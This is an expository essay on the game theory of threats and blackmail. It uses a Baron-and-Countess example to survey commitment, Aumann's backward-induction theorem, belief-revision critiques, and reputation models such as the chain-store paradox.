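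Harrenstein and colleagues describe a conditional extortion as one promise combined with a number of threats. The Baron promises to stay silent if she pays. He doesn't need a lawyer to make this promise credible, because he would rather stay silent anyway.

Committing first can be a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has to commit to rock will lose. Committing to a random choice avoids this, and von Stengel and Zamir showed in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) that a leader who can do so does at least as well as in simultaneous play. Harrenstein and colleagues proved that committing first never hurts in any two-player game with conditional commitments, but that it can hurt with three players. In their counterexample, two players want the same outcome, but one of them has almost no power to hurt the third. If the weak one commits first, the third player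 gets her way. The two allies do better if the stronger one makes the threat first.

Letting more players commit may also make a previously safe game vulnerable to threats. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) gives an example in which one player who can commit cannot change the outcome, but two can. Testing each possible threatener separately would therefore miss the danger.

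An extortionist can promise a reward instead of threatening a punishment. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, analyse an outsider who demands a fee and commits to paying a reward if the target refuses. The reward changes how someone will play in a way that leaves the target worse off. In an example from *Game Manipulators* (2023), an outsider demands 3 from a player and promises that if the player doesn't pay, the outsider will pay him 2 whenever he chooses a particular action.

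To see how a promised gift could hurt, imagine two shops that both keep their prices high. The first shop's profits are:

| | Rival keeps prices high | Rival cuts prices |
|---|---|---|
| **First shop keeps prices high** | 10 | 5 |
| **First shop cuts prices** | 9 | 4 |

The rival does best to match the first shop's prices. The first shop always does better with high prices, so both keep them high and the first shop makes 10. Now the outsider promises the first shop 2 whenever it cuts its prices. This raises the bottom row to 11 if the rival keeps its prices high and 6 if the rival cuts too, so cutting is always better for the first shop. The rival expects this and also cuts, leaving the first shop with 6, including the reward. The first shop should pay the fee of 3, because it would then keep 7.

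Ramírez and colleagues find that for such a scheme to succeed, the reward has to be large enough to create a new equilibrium and remove the old one, and the fee has to be smaller than the target's loss from the change. They limit their analysis to games with exactly one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, which excludes Chicken. The commitment also has to be binding, because the outsider would rather not pay the reward once the target has refused.

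Ramírez and colleagues also assume that the commitment becomes common knowledge. This matters in the example because, if the rival never hears of the reward, it keeps its prices high, and the first shop can refuse the demand, cut its prices and make 11.

### What the target has to know

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) develops a logic for describing who knows whose strategy. Its central device is a list of chains, in which B stands for the Baron and C for the Countess. If the list contains CB, the Countess knows the Baron's strategy. If it contains BCB, he knows that she knows it, and so on for longer chains. His strategy is common knowledge only if the list contains every chain that ends in B.

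The logic models knowledge much as Aumann did. If CB is on the list, the Baron follows his actual strategy in every situation that the Countess considers possible, so she knows what he will do if she refuses. If CB is missing, she still knows the rules of the game, but she can infer from them only that he will either reveal the affair or stay silent.

For a commitment to settle her choice, then, she needs CB. She doesn't need to know *how* he has bound himself, and knowing about the lawyer isn't enough if the lawyer might take a bribe. Her knowledge also has to depend on what the Baron has actually done. In Bagwell's argument, the Countess could be sure that the Baron had bound himself, but only because she expected it, and she would have been just as sure if he had secretly saved the fee. With CB, a different strategy would have given her different knowledge, so he cannot save the fee without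 her knowing. (The logic has no probabilities. In practice she doesn't need certainty to pay, and the maid's reports fall somewhere between knowing and not knowing.)

The Baron needs more than CB if he wants to be certain before he binds himself. Sierra Miranda and Studer illustrate this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. One player can give a second player a hint from which a third can infer that she herself holds a useful card. The third player can infer this only if she knows the first player's strategy, and the first player can safely rely on her doing so only if he knows that she knows it.

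In the same way, the Baron needs BCB to be sure that his threat will work. Neither of them needs common knowledge. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that common knowledge is necessary for a different task, in which one of two people chooses a value without announcing it and the choice must become common knowledge between them.

BCB can easily fail if the Baron doesn't know whether the Countess has read his threat. Suppose he instructs the lawyer, posts the proof to her and leaves the country. If he expects her to pay when the letter reaches her and to refuse when it doesn't, binding himself is worthwhile only if he is at least about 92% sure that it will arrive. The Countess can therefore defend herself by becoming unreachable, which Schelling noted may deter a threat even when the reason for doing it is obvious. If the Baron sees her stop accepting letters before he visits the lawyer, he has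 no reason to go.

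## Does common knowledge of rationality rule out threats that would be costly to carry out?

Without a lawyer to bind him, the Baron has to choose again after a refusal. In the two-move game, the Countess needs only one step of reasoning to see that he would then stay silent. Longer games need longer chains of reasoning. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality is enough to make players follow backward induction in a game of any finite length, so none of them gives in to a threat that the threatener would not want to carry out. Critics have mostly attacked the theorem's assumptions about what players would think after an unexpected move, and a blackmailer's demand can be such a move.

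### Aumann's theorem

The theorem covers finite games in which the players move one at a time and see every earlier move. It also requires that no player be indifferent between outcomes that follow from different choices of his own. The Baron's game meets both conditions.

Apt and Simon (2022) set out the model and the proof in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*. The model keeps the states and groups that Aumann used to define knowledge, but each state also specifies a complete strategy for every player, which covers every point where the player might have to move, including points that play never reaches in that state. Each player knows his own strategy, so it is the same in every state within any one of his groups.

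"Rational" has a special meaning in this model. Take a player *i*, a point *v* where *i* moves, and some other strategy *t* that *i* could have had. Let *h*(*v*, *t*) be what *i* would get if play started at *v* and *i* followed *t* while everyone else kept to their own strategies, and let *h*(*v*, *s*) be what *i* would get with his actual strategy *s*. Player *i* is rational in a state if there is no *v* and no *t* for which

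K_i( *h*(*v*, *t*) > *h*(*v*, *s*) )

is true. In words, he never knows of a strategy that would serve him better from some point onward. This asks less of him than choosing the highest expected payoff, since a player who merely suspects that another strategy is better still counts as rational.

The definition is also demanding, because it applies at every point where *i* might move, even those he knows play will not reach. Aumann calls this "substantive" rationality. If the Countess pays, the Baron never has to act on his plan for a refusal. He is still irrational if he plans to reveal, because he knows that from that point silence would give him 0 and revelation −100.

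According to the theorem, whenever all the players' rationality is common knowledge, each player's strategy is the backward induction strategy at every point in the game.

The proof works backward from the last moves. Let *v* be any point, let *i* be the player who moves there, and suppose we have already shown that common knowledge of rationality leads everyone to follow backward induction at all points after *v*. (If *v* is a last move, there are no later points to consider.) When something is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is. Player *i* therefore knows that everyone will follow backward induction after *v*, and so knows what each choice at *v* would lead to. Because there are no ties, the backward induction choice gives *i* strictly more than any other. If *i* planned a different choice, he would know his own plan, and so would know that the backward induction strategy would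 give him more from *v* onward. A rational player never plans a choice when he knows that another strategy would give him more, so *i* must plan the backward induction choice. The same argument then applies to the point before *v*, and so on back to the start.

In the blackmail game the proof takes two steps, first showing that the Baron plans silence and then that the Countess refuses.

Apt and Simon also repeat Aumann's demonstration that common knowledge of rationality is possible. In a model with just one state, the Countess refuses and the Baron stays silent. Both know everything about this state, both are rational in it, and their rationality is common knowledge. The assumption may have other problems, but it is consistent before play begins.

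### A threat that nobody tests

The outcome of the blackmail game depends on the requirement about unreached points, because a blackmailer hopes never to have to carry out his threat. If the threat works, nothing he does reveals his willingness to ruin himself.

Samet (1993), in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, illustrates this with a small game. Alice can stop, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or let Bob choose between 3 each and 1 each. Suppose Alice is sure that Bob would foolishly choose 1 each. She then rationally stops, and Bob does nothing irrational because he never gets to choose.

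The Countess can be in the same position. In a model with one state, she pays, and the Baron would reveal if she refused. She knows she would lose 100 by refusing, so it is rational for her to pay. The Baron does nothing irrational, because he never has to carry out his threat. The threat therefore works even though it is common knowledge that both behave rationally at every point that play actually reaches.

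Aumann calls this weaker condition "material" rationality and accepts that it doesn't lead to backward induction in general. But he found one famous game where it does. The Centipede, which Robert Rosenthal devised, came up earlier in a four-move version. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses payoffs that give the following game when there are three moves. Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop the game or pass:

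| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops at move 1** | 2 | 1 |
| **Bob stops at move 2** | 1 | 4 |
| **Ann stops at move 3** | 4 | 3 |
| **Nobody stops** | 3 | 6 |

At move 3 Ann prefers 4 to 3, so she stops. At move 2 Bob expects this and prefers 4 to 3, so he stops. At move 1 Ann prefers 2 to 1, so she stops at once, although both would do better if the game reached move 3. (People who play such games for money often pass at first.)

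Aumann's 1998 proof does not depend on what anyone would do at an unreached point. Across all the states in which material rationality is common knowledge, there is a latest move that play reaches. If it is move 3, then Bob passed at move 2 in a state where play got that far. He knew that nobody would get past move 3, so he knew that passing would bring him 3 and stopping 4. He was therefore irrational at a point that play reached, which contradicts the assumption. If the latest move is move 2, the same reasoning applies to Ann, who passed at move 1 knowing that Bob would stop. The latest move must therefore be move 1.

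In this proof, Aumann judges each choice by what the player knows when his turn comes, rather than at the start of the game. Suppose that at the start Bob cannot tell whether Ann will pass and then stop at move 3, or stop at once although she would have passed at move 3. In the first case, passing lowers Bob's payoff by 1. In the second, passing would have raised it by 2, but his turn never comes. Judged by what he knows at the start, Bob may plan to pass, because he doesn't know that stopping is better. But if his turn comes, he knows that Ann will stop at move 3, so he should stop first.

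No similar proof can protect the Countess. The Centipede argument relies on a mistake at the move before the one that ends play, but if the Countess pays, her first move ends play, so there is no earlier move that could be a mistake. Protecting her requires an assumption about what the Baron would do if she refused.

Samet objects that Aumann's model doesn't explain assumptions like "if she refuses, he reveals". In a state where she pays, she doesn't refuse and he doesn't reveal, whether the Baron planned to respond to a refusal by revealing or by staying silent. The model-builder writes one plan or the other into the state. Samet's own model starts with what the players actually do and adds a separate account of what each thinks would follow if something else happened.

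### The surprised player

Suppose that Ann passes at move 1 of the Centipede. Bob now has to explain why she did. *Epistemic Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2012) gives two possible explanations for a three-move game of the same kind. Ann may doubt that Bob is rational or that he expects her to stop at move 3. Alternatively, she may have made a mistake. In either case, rationality is no longer common knowledge.

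Bob's reason for stopping was that a rational Ann would stop at move 3. If she has just made a mistake, she may make another. Passing gives him 3 if she stops and 6 if she passes, while stopping gives him 4, so he should pass if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that she will pass again. And if Ann expects him to think this way, she has a good reason to pass at move 1, since she can then stop at move 3 with 4 instead of 2.

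The economist Binmore raised this kind of objection in 1987, arguing that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward induction strategies after someone had departed from the expected path. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge*, described how the assumption of common knowledge becomes inconsistent, at some point in the game, with the fact that play has reached that point. Philip Reny argued that in a large class of games, rationality cannot remain common knowledge throughout. Dekel and Gul separate critics who find the standard models incomplete, including Binmore, Samet and Stalnaker, from those who find common knowledge of rationality itself problematic or inconsistent, including Bicchieri.

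Aumann replied that the objection is unsound and that his 1998 proof avoids the issue in the Centipede anyway. The proof assumes that rationality is common knowledge at the start of the game, and under that assumption Ann stops. This is compatible with Reny's claim, because rationality can be common knowledge at the start and stop being common knowledge if Ann passes. But it leaves open how to judge Bob's plan for responding to a pass that he is sure will not happen.

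### A demand as a surprise

In the two-move game, the Countess has nothing to interpret, because the Baron does nothing before she chooses. If making a demand costs him 1, his letter becomes the first of three moves. With his payoffs first:

- he makes no demand: (0, 0)
- he demands and she pays: (9, −10)
- he demands, she refuses and he stays silent: (−1, 0)
- he demands, she refuses and he reveals: (−101, −100)

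By backward induction, the blackmailer would stay silent at the end, so his target would refuse, and so he would not write to her. Common knowledge of rationality therefore rules out sending a letter, as it does Ann's pass.

Suppose the Baron sends the letter anyway. He may be a sensible man who wrongly expects her to pay, in which case she can safely refuse. Or he may be someone who does things that hurt him, such as revealing the affair. If the letter raises her estimate of the chance that he would reveal it to 10%, her critical probability, she should pay. A clever Baron can foresee that a letter that looks like a mistake will have this effect, so it becomes sensible for him to send it.

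This argument depends entirely on how the Countess changes her mind, not on him becoming more willing to ruin himself. Rationality alone doesn't determine how she will change it.

### Two readings of "would"

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made belief revision central to the dispute. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), he noted that game theorists sometimes wonder why it should matter what would happen if something the players know to be true were false. He answered in *Belief revision in games* (1998) that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and his policy for revising them when surprised.

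Stalnaker constructed a case in which rationality is common knowledge and the players still depart from backward induction. This looks like a counterexample to Aumann's theorem. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, showed that both results are correct and that they use different meanings of "would". Pacuit and Roy work through the following example. Ann and Bob again take turns to stop or pass, with these payoffs:

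| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops at move 1** | 2 | 2 |
| **Bob stops at move 2** | 1 | 1 |
| **Ann stops at move 3** | 0 | 0 |
| **Nobody stops** | 3 | 3 |

Backward induction gives the happy result here. Ann would pass at move 3, so Bob should pass, so Ann should pass, and they get 3 each. Now consider three states:

- *w*1: Ann stops at once but would pass at move 3, and Bob would stop at move 2
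- *w*2: Ann passes at move 1 and would pass at move 3, and Bob stops at move 2
- *w*3: Ann passes at move 1 but would stop at move 3, and Bob stops at move 2

Let the actual state be *w*1, and suppose that Ann and Bob both know this. If the state were *w*2 or *w*3, Bob would not know which of the two it was.

Ann is rational to stop at move 1 because she knows that if she passed, Bob would stop at move 2, and she would get 1 instead of 2. Whether Bob's plan is rational depends on how we read "if his turn came". Aumann judges it by what Bob knows in *w*1. Bob knows there that Ann would pass at move 3, so passing would give him 3 and stopping would give him 1. On this reading, his plan to stop is irrational, so not everyone is rational in *w*1.

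In Halpern's version of Stalnaker's approach, we judge Bob by what he would know in the state nearest to *w*1 in which his turn comes. That state is *w*2, where Ann's first move is different but the plans for the rest of the game are the same. In *w*2, Bob can't rule out *w*3, where Ann would stop at move 3 and leave him with nothing. He doesn't know that passing is better, so his plan to stop is rational. Ann's plan for move 3 is rational too. We judge it in one of the model's two other states, in both of which Bob passes. Since both players know that the state is *w*1, it is common knowledge that they are rational, but they get 2 each instead of 3.

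Pacuit and Roy attribute this to how Bob revises his beliefs. In *w*1 it is common knowledge that Ann would pass at move 3, but if she passed at move 1, Bob would start to think she might stop at move 3. Halpern identified a condition that prevents this by requiring that a surprise never make a player consider possible any later behaviour he had ruled out. With this condition, which is built into Aumann's model, common knowledge of rationality again implies backward induction, even on Stalnaker's reading.

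Stalnaker's reading doesn't help the Baron in the two-move game. He moves last and doesn't have to predict what anyone will do next, so no surprise can change his best choice. The Countess knows this, so she refuses.

It doesn't help him in the three-move game either, as long as the players *know* each other to be rational. Knowledge is always true, so even if he writes, his letter cannot overturn what the Countess knows. It could change her mind about him only if she merely believed he was rational. She still knows that he is rational and would stay silent, so she refuses. He knows that she will refuse, so he knows that writing would only lower his payoff by 1.

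### Common certainty before the letter arrives

Suppose the Baron and the Countess are each certain that the other is rational, but new evidence could change their minds. Elchanan Ben-Porath found that common certainty of rationality at the start of a game does not guarantee backward induction. Clausing (2004), in *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, reaches the same conclusion in a formal logic, even when the common belief is true.

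Blackmail can succeed under these conditions, as in the Baron's three-move game. The Baron writes to the Countess because he is sure she will pay, though he would not reveal the affair if she refused. Before the letter arrives, the Countess is sure that he is rational and expects her to refuse, and therefore that he will not write. When it arrives, she realizes she was wrong about something, decides there is a 20% chance he would reveal the affair, and pays.

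The Baron and the Countess both acted rationally on their beliefs, and at the start each was correctly certain that the other was rational. The Countess thought the Baron expected a refusal because he took her for a woman who would trust his good sense even after a letter. Such a woman would be rational too, and she would expect a rational Baron not to write. Before play began, then, nobody at any level of this chain of beliefs doubted anyone's rationality. The Countess's only mistake was about what the Baron expected her to do, and so about whether he would write, but it was enough for her to lose 10.

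In 2013 Samet showed that common belief in rationality still implies backward induction if we keep Aumann's definition of rationality and replace "knows" with "believes" throughout. Ben-Porath's result differs because he uses different beliefs to judge a plan, not simply because he replaces knowledge with belief. Before the letter arrives, the Countess believes that the Baron would stay silent if she refused. Her plan to pay if he writes is a bad one given that belief, so Samet's version counts her as irrational. Ben-Porath judges the plan by what she would believe after reading the letter, when paying has become the sensible choice.

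Ben-Porath's standard is more natural for a real target, because the Countess will decide with the letter in her hand. To protect her, we need an assumption about what she will believe then.

### Knowing only about later moves

Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, look for the least that players must know in Aumann's model to play backward induction. They observe that the proof uses only what each player knows about those who move after him. He has to predict their moves, but the rationality of those who have already moved makes no difference to what he should do next.

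Their condition, "forward knowledge of rationality", requires the last players to move to be rational. Each earlier player must be rational and know that the players after him meet the condition. In the two-move game, this only requires the Countess to be rational and to know that the Baron is, which she already needed in order to refuse.

Balkenborg and Winter prove that forward knowledge of rationality is sufficient for backward induction. It is also necessary in the sense that it is implied by any other condition that mentions only the players' rationality and their knowledge of it, and that guarantees backward induction in every game with the same order of moves. So if a Countess in the two-move game pays, either she was not rational or she didn't know that the Baron would be.

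They suspect that the apparent contradictions come from assuming that players know others were rational at earlier points. Forward knowledge doesn't require that assumption. The Countess can regard the Baron's letter as a blunder and still refuse, as long as she knows he will be rational when he has to decide whether to ruin himself.

This is coherent, but it requires her to treat the man who wrote the letter and the man who will answer her refusal almost as two different people. Balkenborg and Winter give every player only one decision point, so in their main analysis different people make the two moves. They argue that this restriction isn't serious for their mathematical results. The restriction matters more for whether the condition is realistic. If the Baron wrote while drunk and will be sober when he reads her answer, she may reasonably excuse the letter. But if recklessness is part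 of his character, the letter is also evidence about his next move, and she no longer has the knowledge that the condition requires.

### Reading a surprising demand as rational

Another approach assumes that the Countess first looks for a sensible explanation. In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) say that a person strongly believes something if she believes it at the start and keeps believing it until the evidence rules it out. They call such a belief a "working hypothesis". A player who strongly believes that her opponent is rational will interpret a surprising move as rational if some beliefs he might hold would make it so.

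The letter passes this test. A rational Baron would write it if he expected the Countess to pay, since he would then gain 9, so she still believes he is rational. A rational Baron stays silent after a refusal, so she refuses. If he is rational and foresees this, he doesn't write.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi repeat this reasoning at higher levels. Each player explains a surprising move by assuming the other is as strategically sophisticated as the evidence allows. When a letter comes, the Countess can still believe that the Baron is rational, but not that he understands how she thinks. She therefore concludes that he is bluffing and has underestimated her.

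In general, if the players are rational and have common strong belief in rationality, play follows the backward induction path in games of this kind, though the players may still have different plans for points off that path. In their 2012 lectures, Pacuit and Roy called this the dominant view of when backward induction follows. Common strong belief in rationality also restores the happy result in Stalnaker's example. When Ann passes at move 1, she gives up a certain 2, and she can get more only by passing again at move 3, which gives her 3. If Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he expects her to pass again, so he passes too.

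The result holds only if the model includes every set of beliefs a player could have. Otherwise, the Countess may fail to find a sensible explanation for a letter because the model leaves it out. If the only rational Baron she can imagine expects a refusal, she will conclude from a letter that he is irrational, and she may panic.

Strong belief also has a limit that a threatener might hope to exploit. Suppose that making the demand costs the Baron 11 instead of 1. He then ends up with −1 even if the Countess pays, so no belief about her could justify sending the letter. If it arrives anyway, she has to give up her assumption that he is rational, and the theory no longer predicts what he will do next. She may well pay. But a rational Baron can't profit from this in a single game, because he would do better not to send the letter.

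The Countess might also learn something new from the letter about what the Baron wants. Perea (2004), in *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, studies players who always assume that their opponents are playing optimally and who explain surprises by changing their view of the opponents' preferences as little as they can. A small change is enough to explain the Baron's letter. If he enjoys writing menacing letters and the pleasure is worth a little more than 1 to him, he has reason to send one even if he expects a refusal, and he would still never choose ruin. The Countess would have to change her view of him far more to conclude that he prefers −100 to 0. If she makes only the smallest change that explains the letter, she refuses.

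A target who doesn't revise her beliefs this way isn't making a logical error. She might assign some probability to the Baron craving revenge, and with a critical probability of 10%, a small one would be enough.

### What is proved, and what depends on "would"

All these results can be true together, because they start from different assumptions. Their consequences for the Baron are as follows:

| Assumption | Can the threat work in the two-move game? | Can it work if he first has to spend 1 on the demand? |
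|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge of rationality at every point, with plans judged by what players know at the start (Aumann) | No | No |
| The same, with plans judged by what players would know after a surprise (Stalnaker) | No | No |
| Common certainty of rationality at the start, with beliefs open to revision (Ben-Porath) | No | Yes |
| Rationality and common strong belief in rationality (Battigalli and Siniscalchi) | No | No |
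| Common knowledge of rationality only at points that play reaches | Yes | Yes |

Each answer can be proved from the assumption on its left, but no proof can show which assumption describes a particular Countess. The threat works in the bottom row because nothing is assumed about what the Baron would do if she refused, and in the middle row because of what she would believe about him if he wrote.

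Binmore, who spent years arguing against Aumann's conclusion, came to a similar view of the disagreement. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), he argued that Aumann's claim can be justified if we interpret "knowledge" suitably. On such an interpretation, knowing that the Baron is rational involves a very firm commitment to keep treating him as rational whatever he does, even after he sends a blackmail letter.

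## How does a small doubt about rationality make threats effective?

A Countess who keeps believing the Baron is rational, whatever he does, can ignore his letters. Few real targets would hold that belief so firmly. If the two meet only once, a doubt below her critical probability of 10% makes no difference. But if the Baron faces many targets one after another, and each can see how he treated the earlier ones, a much smaller doubt can make nearly all of them pay.

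### The chain-store paradox

The standard model of this is about shops. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, a paper that reached a journal in 1978, imagined a chain with branches in a finite number of towns. In each town one possible competitor decides whether to enter the market. The competitors choose one after another and see everything that has happened so far. When one enters, the chain can start a price war or give way and share the market. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give the payoffs in each town as follows, where *a* is more than 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1:

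| | Chain gets | Entrant gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | *a* | 0 |
| **Entrant enters, chain gives way** | 0 | *b* |
| **Entrant enters, chain fights** | −1 | *b* − 1 |

This has the same structure as the blackmail game, with staying out in place of paying and a price war in place of revealing the affair. The entrant's critical probability is *b*.

In the last town, a rational chain gives way because there is nobody left to frighten off, so the last entrant enters. A fight in the second-last town therefore can't change what happens in the last, so the chain gives way there too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, so the chain doesn't fight the first few entrants, even though that seems an obvious way to frighten off the rest. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) note in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even if the chain has fought every entrant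 so far, the next one should still expect no fight.

Selten accepted the logic but did not expect well-informed people to follow it. He thought explaining their behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

### A doubt of one in a thousand

Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, gave a different explanation. In their models, the entrants think there is a small probability that the chain is a commitment type, an opponent that follows a fixed rule regardless of the consequences. Here the rule is to fight every entrant. Kreps and Wilson's "tough" chain enjoys fighting, while Milgrom and Roberts's fights mechanically. In both models, an ordinary chain can gain by imitating the tough one.

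The chain's reputation, *p*, is the probability that entrants currently assign to its being tough. Entrants are numbered in reverse order, so entrant 1 is the last. An ordinary chain has no reason to fight entrant 1, so entrant 1 would face a fight with probability *p* and stays out if *p* is above *b*.

Entrant 2 faces a higher risk of a fight than entrant 1, because an ordinary chain might fight entrant 2 to make entrant 1 think it is tough. Suppose *p* is below *b*. If an ordinary chain always fought entrant 2, entrant 1 would learn nothing from the fight and would enter anyway, so the chain would gain nothing by fighting. If an ordinary chain never fought entrant 2, entrant 1 would conclude from a fight that the chain was tough and stay out, so an ordinary chain would want to fight. In equilibrium, an ordinary chain fights just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to exactly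 *b*, where entrant 1 is indifferent between entering and staying out.

Because a tough chain always fights, its reputation after a fight is *p* divided by the overall probability of a fight. For the result to be *b*, the overall probability has to be *p*/*b*. Entrant 2 stays out if this is above *b*, which means that *p* is above *b*². Repeating the step gives *b*³ for entrant 3, and in general:

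entrant *n* stays out if *p* > *b*ⁿ

The threshold shrinks very quickly as *n* grows. Let *b* be 1/2 and let the chain start with a reputation of 1 in 1,000:

| Entrants left | Reputation needed to deter | Chance of a fight | Entrant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 2,048 | 100% | Stays out |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 51% | Stays out |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 26% | Enters |

In a row of a hundred towns, the first 91 entrants stay out. Without a price war, nobody learns anything about the chain, so its reputation is still 1 in 1,000 when entrant 9, counting back from the last town, comes in.

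The chain then has a 74% chance of giving way. Only an ordinary chain ever does so, so its reputation falls to zero and the other eight entrants all come in unopposed. If the chain fights, its reputation rises to 1 in 256, which is exactly the threshold at which entrant 8 is indifferent between entering and staying out. Entrant 8 stays out with probability 1/*a*. This makes an ordinary chain indifferent between fighting and giving way, because it loses 1 by fighting and gains *a* with probability 1/*a*. If entrant 8 comes in and the chain fights again, its reputation doubles to 1 in 128.

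A chain that has given way once cannot regain its reputation in this equilibrium, because the entrants disregard any later fight. Kreps and Wilson admitted that they had made reputation easy to destroy, but they thought this was part of its power, since an ordinary chain fights early on because giving way once would be so expensive. They also had to assume that a fight never makes entrants think the chain *less* tough. Without this assumption, there are odd equilibria in which even a tough chain gives way for fear of looking weak.

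The chain earns nothing in any town if there is no doubt, but with any doubt, however small, its average earnings per town approach *a* as the row gets longer.

Milgrom and Roberts calculated the maximum number of entrants that a chain that always fights would have to face. Suppose a price war is worth 0 to an entrant, entering unopposed is worth 1, and staying out is worth at least 0.75. An entrant then enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is 25% or less. The chain's reputation is the probability entrants assign to its being a chain that always fights, and each fight at least quadruples it. However many towns there are, the chain fights at most four times before everyone stays out if that probability starts at 1 in 1,000, nine times if it starts at 1 in a million, and fourteen times if it starts at 1 in a billion.

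### When everyone knows the threat is empty

A threat can work in these models even if every target knows that the threatener is ordinary, as long as this is not common knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two entrants, which carries over to the Baron. Suppose he has two targets, first the Countess and then a Duke who will see how he treats her, and that revealing either secret would cost him only 2. There are three equally likely states:

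- *a*: the Baron is vengeful and reveals whenever a target refuses
- *b*: the Baron is ordinary, but the Duke cannot tell this state from *a*
- *c*: the Baron is ordinary, and the Duke knows it

The Countess always knows the state. The Baron knows his own character, but he cannot tell *b* from *c*, so he doesn't know whether the Duke knows it too.

Suppose the actual state is *c*, where all three know that the Baron is ordinary. If the Countess refuses and he stays silent, the Duke will refuse too, and the Baron gets nothing. If he reveals her secret, he loses 2. But as far as he knows, there is an even chance that the state is *b*, in which case the Duke would still think him 50% likely to be vengeful and would pay 10. Revealing the secret is therefore worth 3 to him on average. The Countess can work this out, so she pays.

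In state *c*, the Countess and the Baron have common knowledge between them that he is ordinary, and so do the Countess and the Duke. The Baron and the Duke are the only pair without this common knowledge, and that is enough to make the Countess lose 10.

### A patient blackmailer

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result. One long-run player faces a series of opponents who each play once and see all earlier play. His Stackelberg strategy is the non-random strategy he would most like to commit to. If his opponents assign any positive probability to his being a type who always plays it, and he is sufficiently patient, his payoff in every Nash equilibrium is almost as high as commitment would give him, or higher.

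Manea, in *Reputation*, writes this payoff as

*u*₁\* = max over *a*₁ of min over σ₂ in BR₂(*a*₁) of *u*₁(*a*₁, σ₂)

The long-run player picks the action *a*₁ that gives him the highest payoff when his opponent makes a best reply, where BR₂ is the set of best replies to *a*₁. If there are several, he assumes his opponent will choose the one that is worst for him. Manea contrasts this with a game that is common knowledge, where a patient player might end up with any payoff above a certain minimum, including low ones that adding the commitment type rules out.

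The Baron's Stackelberg strategy is to reveal after any refusal, and committing to it would bring him 10. Suppose he faces an endless series of targets and can suffer his loss of 100 more than once. The targets start with a 0.2% estimate that he is a man who always reveals after a refusal. A target refuses only if she puts the chance of revelation at 10% or less, so if he then reveals, the next target's estimate that he is such a man is at least ten times higher. The estimate rises to at least 2% after one refusal and at least 20% after two, and from then on every target pays.

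A Baron who always carries out his threat therefore meets at most two refusals. The worst case for him is that they come first. Let *d* be his discount factor, the value he puts today on receiving 1 at the next meeting. His average payoff is then at least

−100(1 − *d*²) + 10*d*²

This is about 9.8 if *d* is 0.999 and 7.8 if *d* is 0.99. If *d* is 0.9, it is about −11, and he could do better by never making a threat. A patient Baron is guaranteed almost as much from his reputation as he would get from binding himself with a lawyer, but an impatient one is not.

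Fudenberg and Levine had to modify their result for games where the players don't move simultaneously, because opponents may be unable to tell some strategies apart. A target who pays never learns what the Baron would have done if she had refused. That doesn't hurt the Baron, who wanted her to pay, but the same ignorance would hurt an honest shopkeeper whose customers never try the goods. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) also discusses a later finding that reputations can be temporary, because opponents who see past actions only through noisy signals may eventually learn what the long-run player is really like.

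Blackmail fits these assumptions imperfectly because everyone hears about a scandal but usually not about a target who refused and came to no harm. Later targets who know only about the scandals may think the Baron is more dangerous than he is, so a target who refused safely can help them by telling them. Carrying out threats also makes people less willing to deal with the threatener in other ways. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively predicts that these effects will be bad for the threatener in most cases.

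### A target with many blackmailers

The Countess can build a reputation too. Suppose many Barons decide, one after another, whether to bind themselves to the same threat against her. As we saw earlier, a 1-in-11 chance that she will refuse is about enough to deter them.

If the Barons start out thinking there is a 1-in-500 chance that she never pays, each refusal raises their estimate at least elevenfold, first to 2.2% and then to 24%. After two refusals, nobody threatens her again. But she loses 100 each time she refuses, compared with 10 if she pays. A refusal has to deter more than nine later blackmailers to make up the difference, so she needs to expect many of them and to care about the future. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the related point that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost the target much more than that if it attracts other extortionists.

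Bluffers are harder to deter, since they risk nothing by asking, but she loses nothing by refusing them.

In these examples only one side has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson found that if the same two parties meet repeatedly and each may be tough, both can keep fighting, each hoping the other will give in first, much like two stubborn bargainers dividing a surplus.

### How fragile is common knowledge?

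In the Duke's case, the gap in common knowledge was only a few steps up the chain of beliefs about beliefs. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989, with the electronic mail game, that much more remote gaps can also matter. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, describes a version in which two players, Row and Column, each choose a safe or a bold action. A coin toss decides which of two games they play. A safe player always gets 0 in either game. In the bad game, a bold player always loses 2. In the good game, two bold players get 1 each, but a player who is bold alone loses 2.

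Only Row learns the result of the toss. If the game is good, Row's computer sends a message to Column's, which automatically confirms it. Row's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent.

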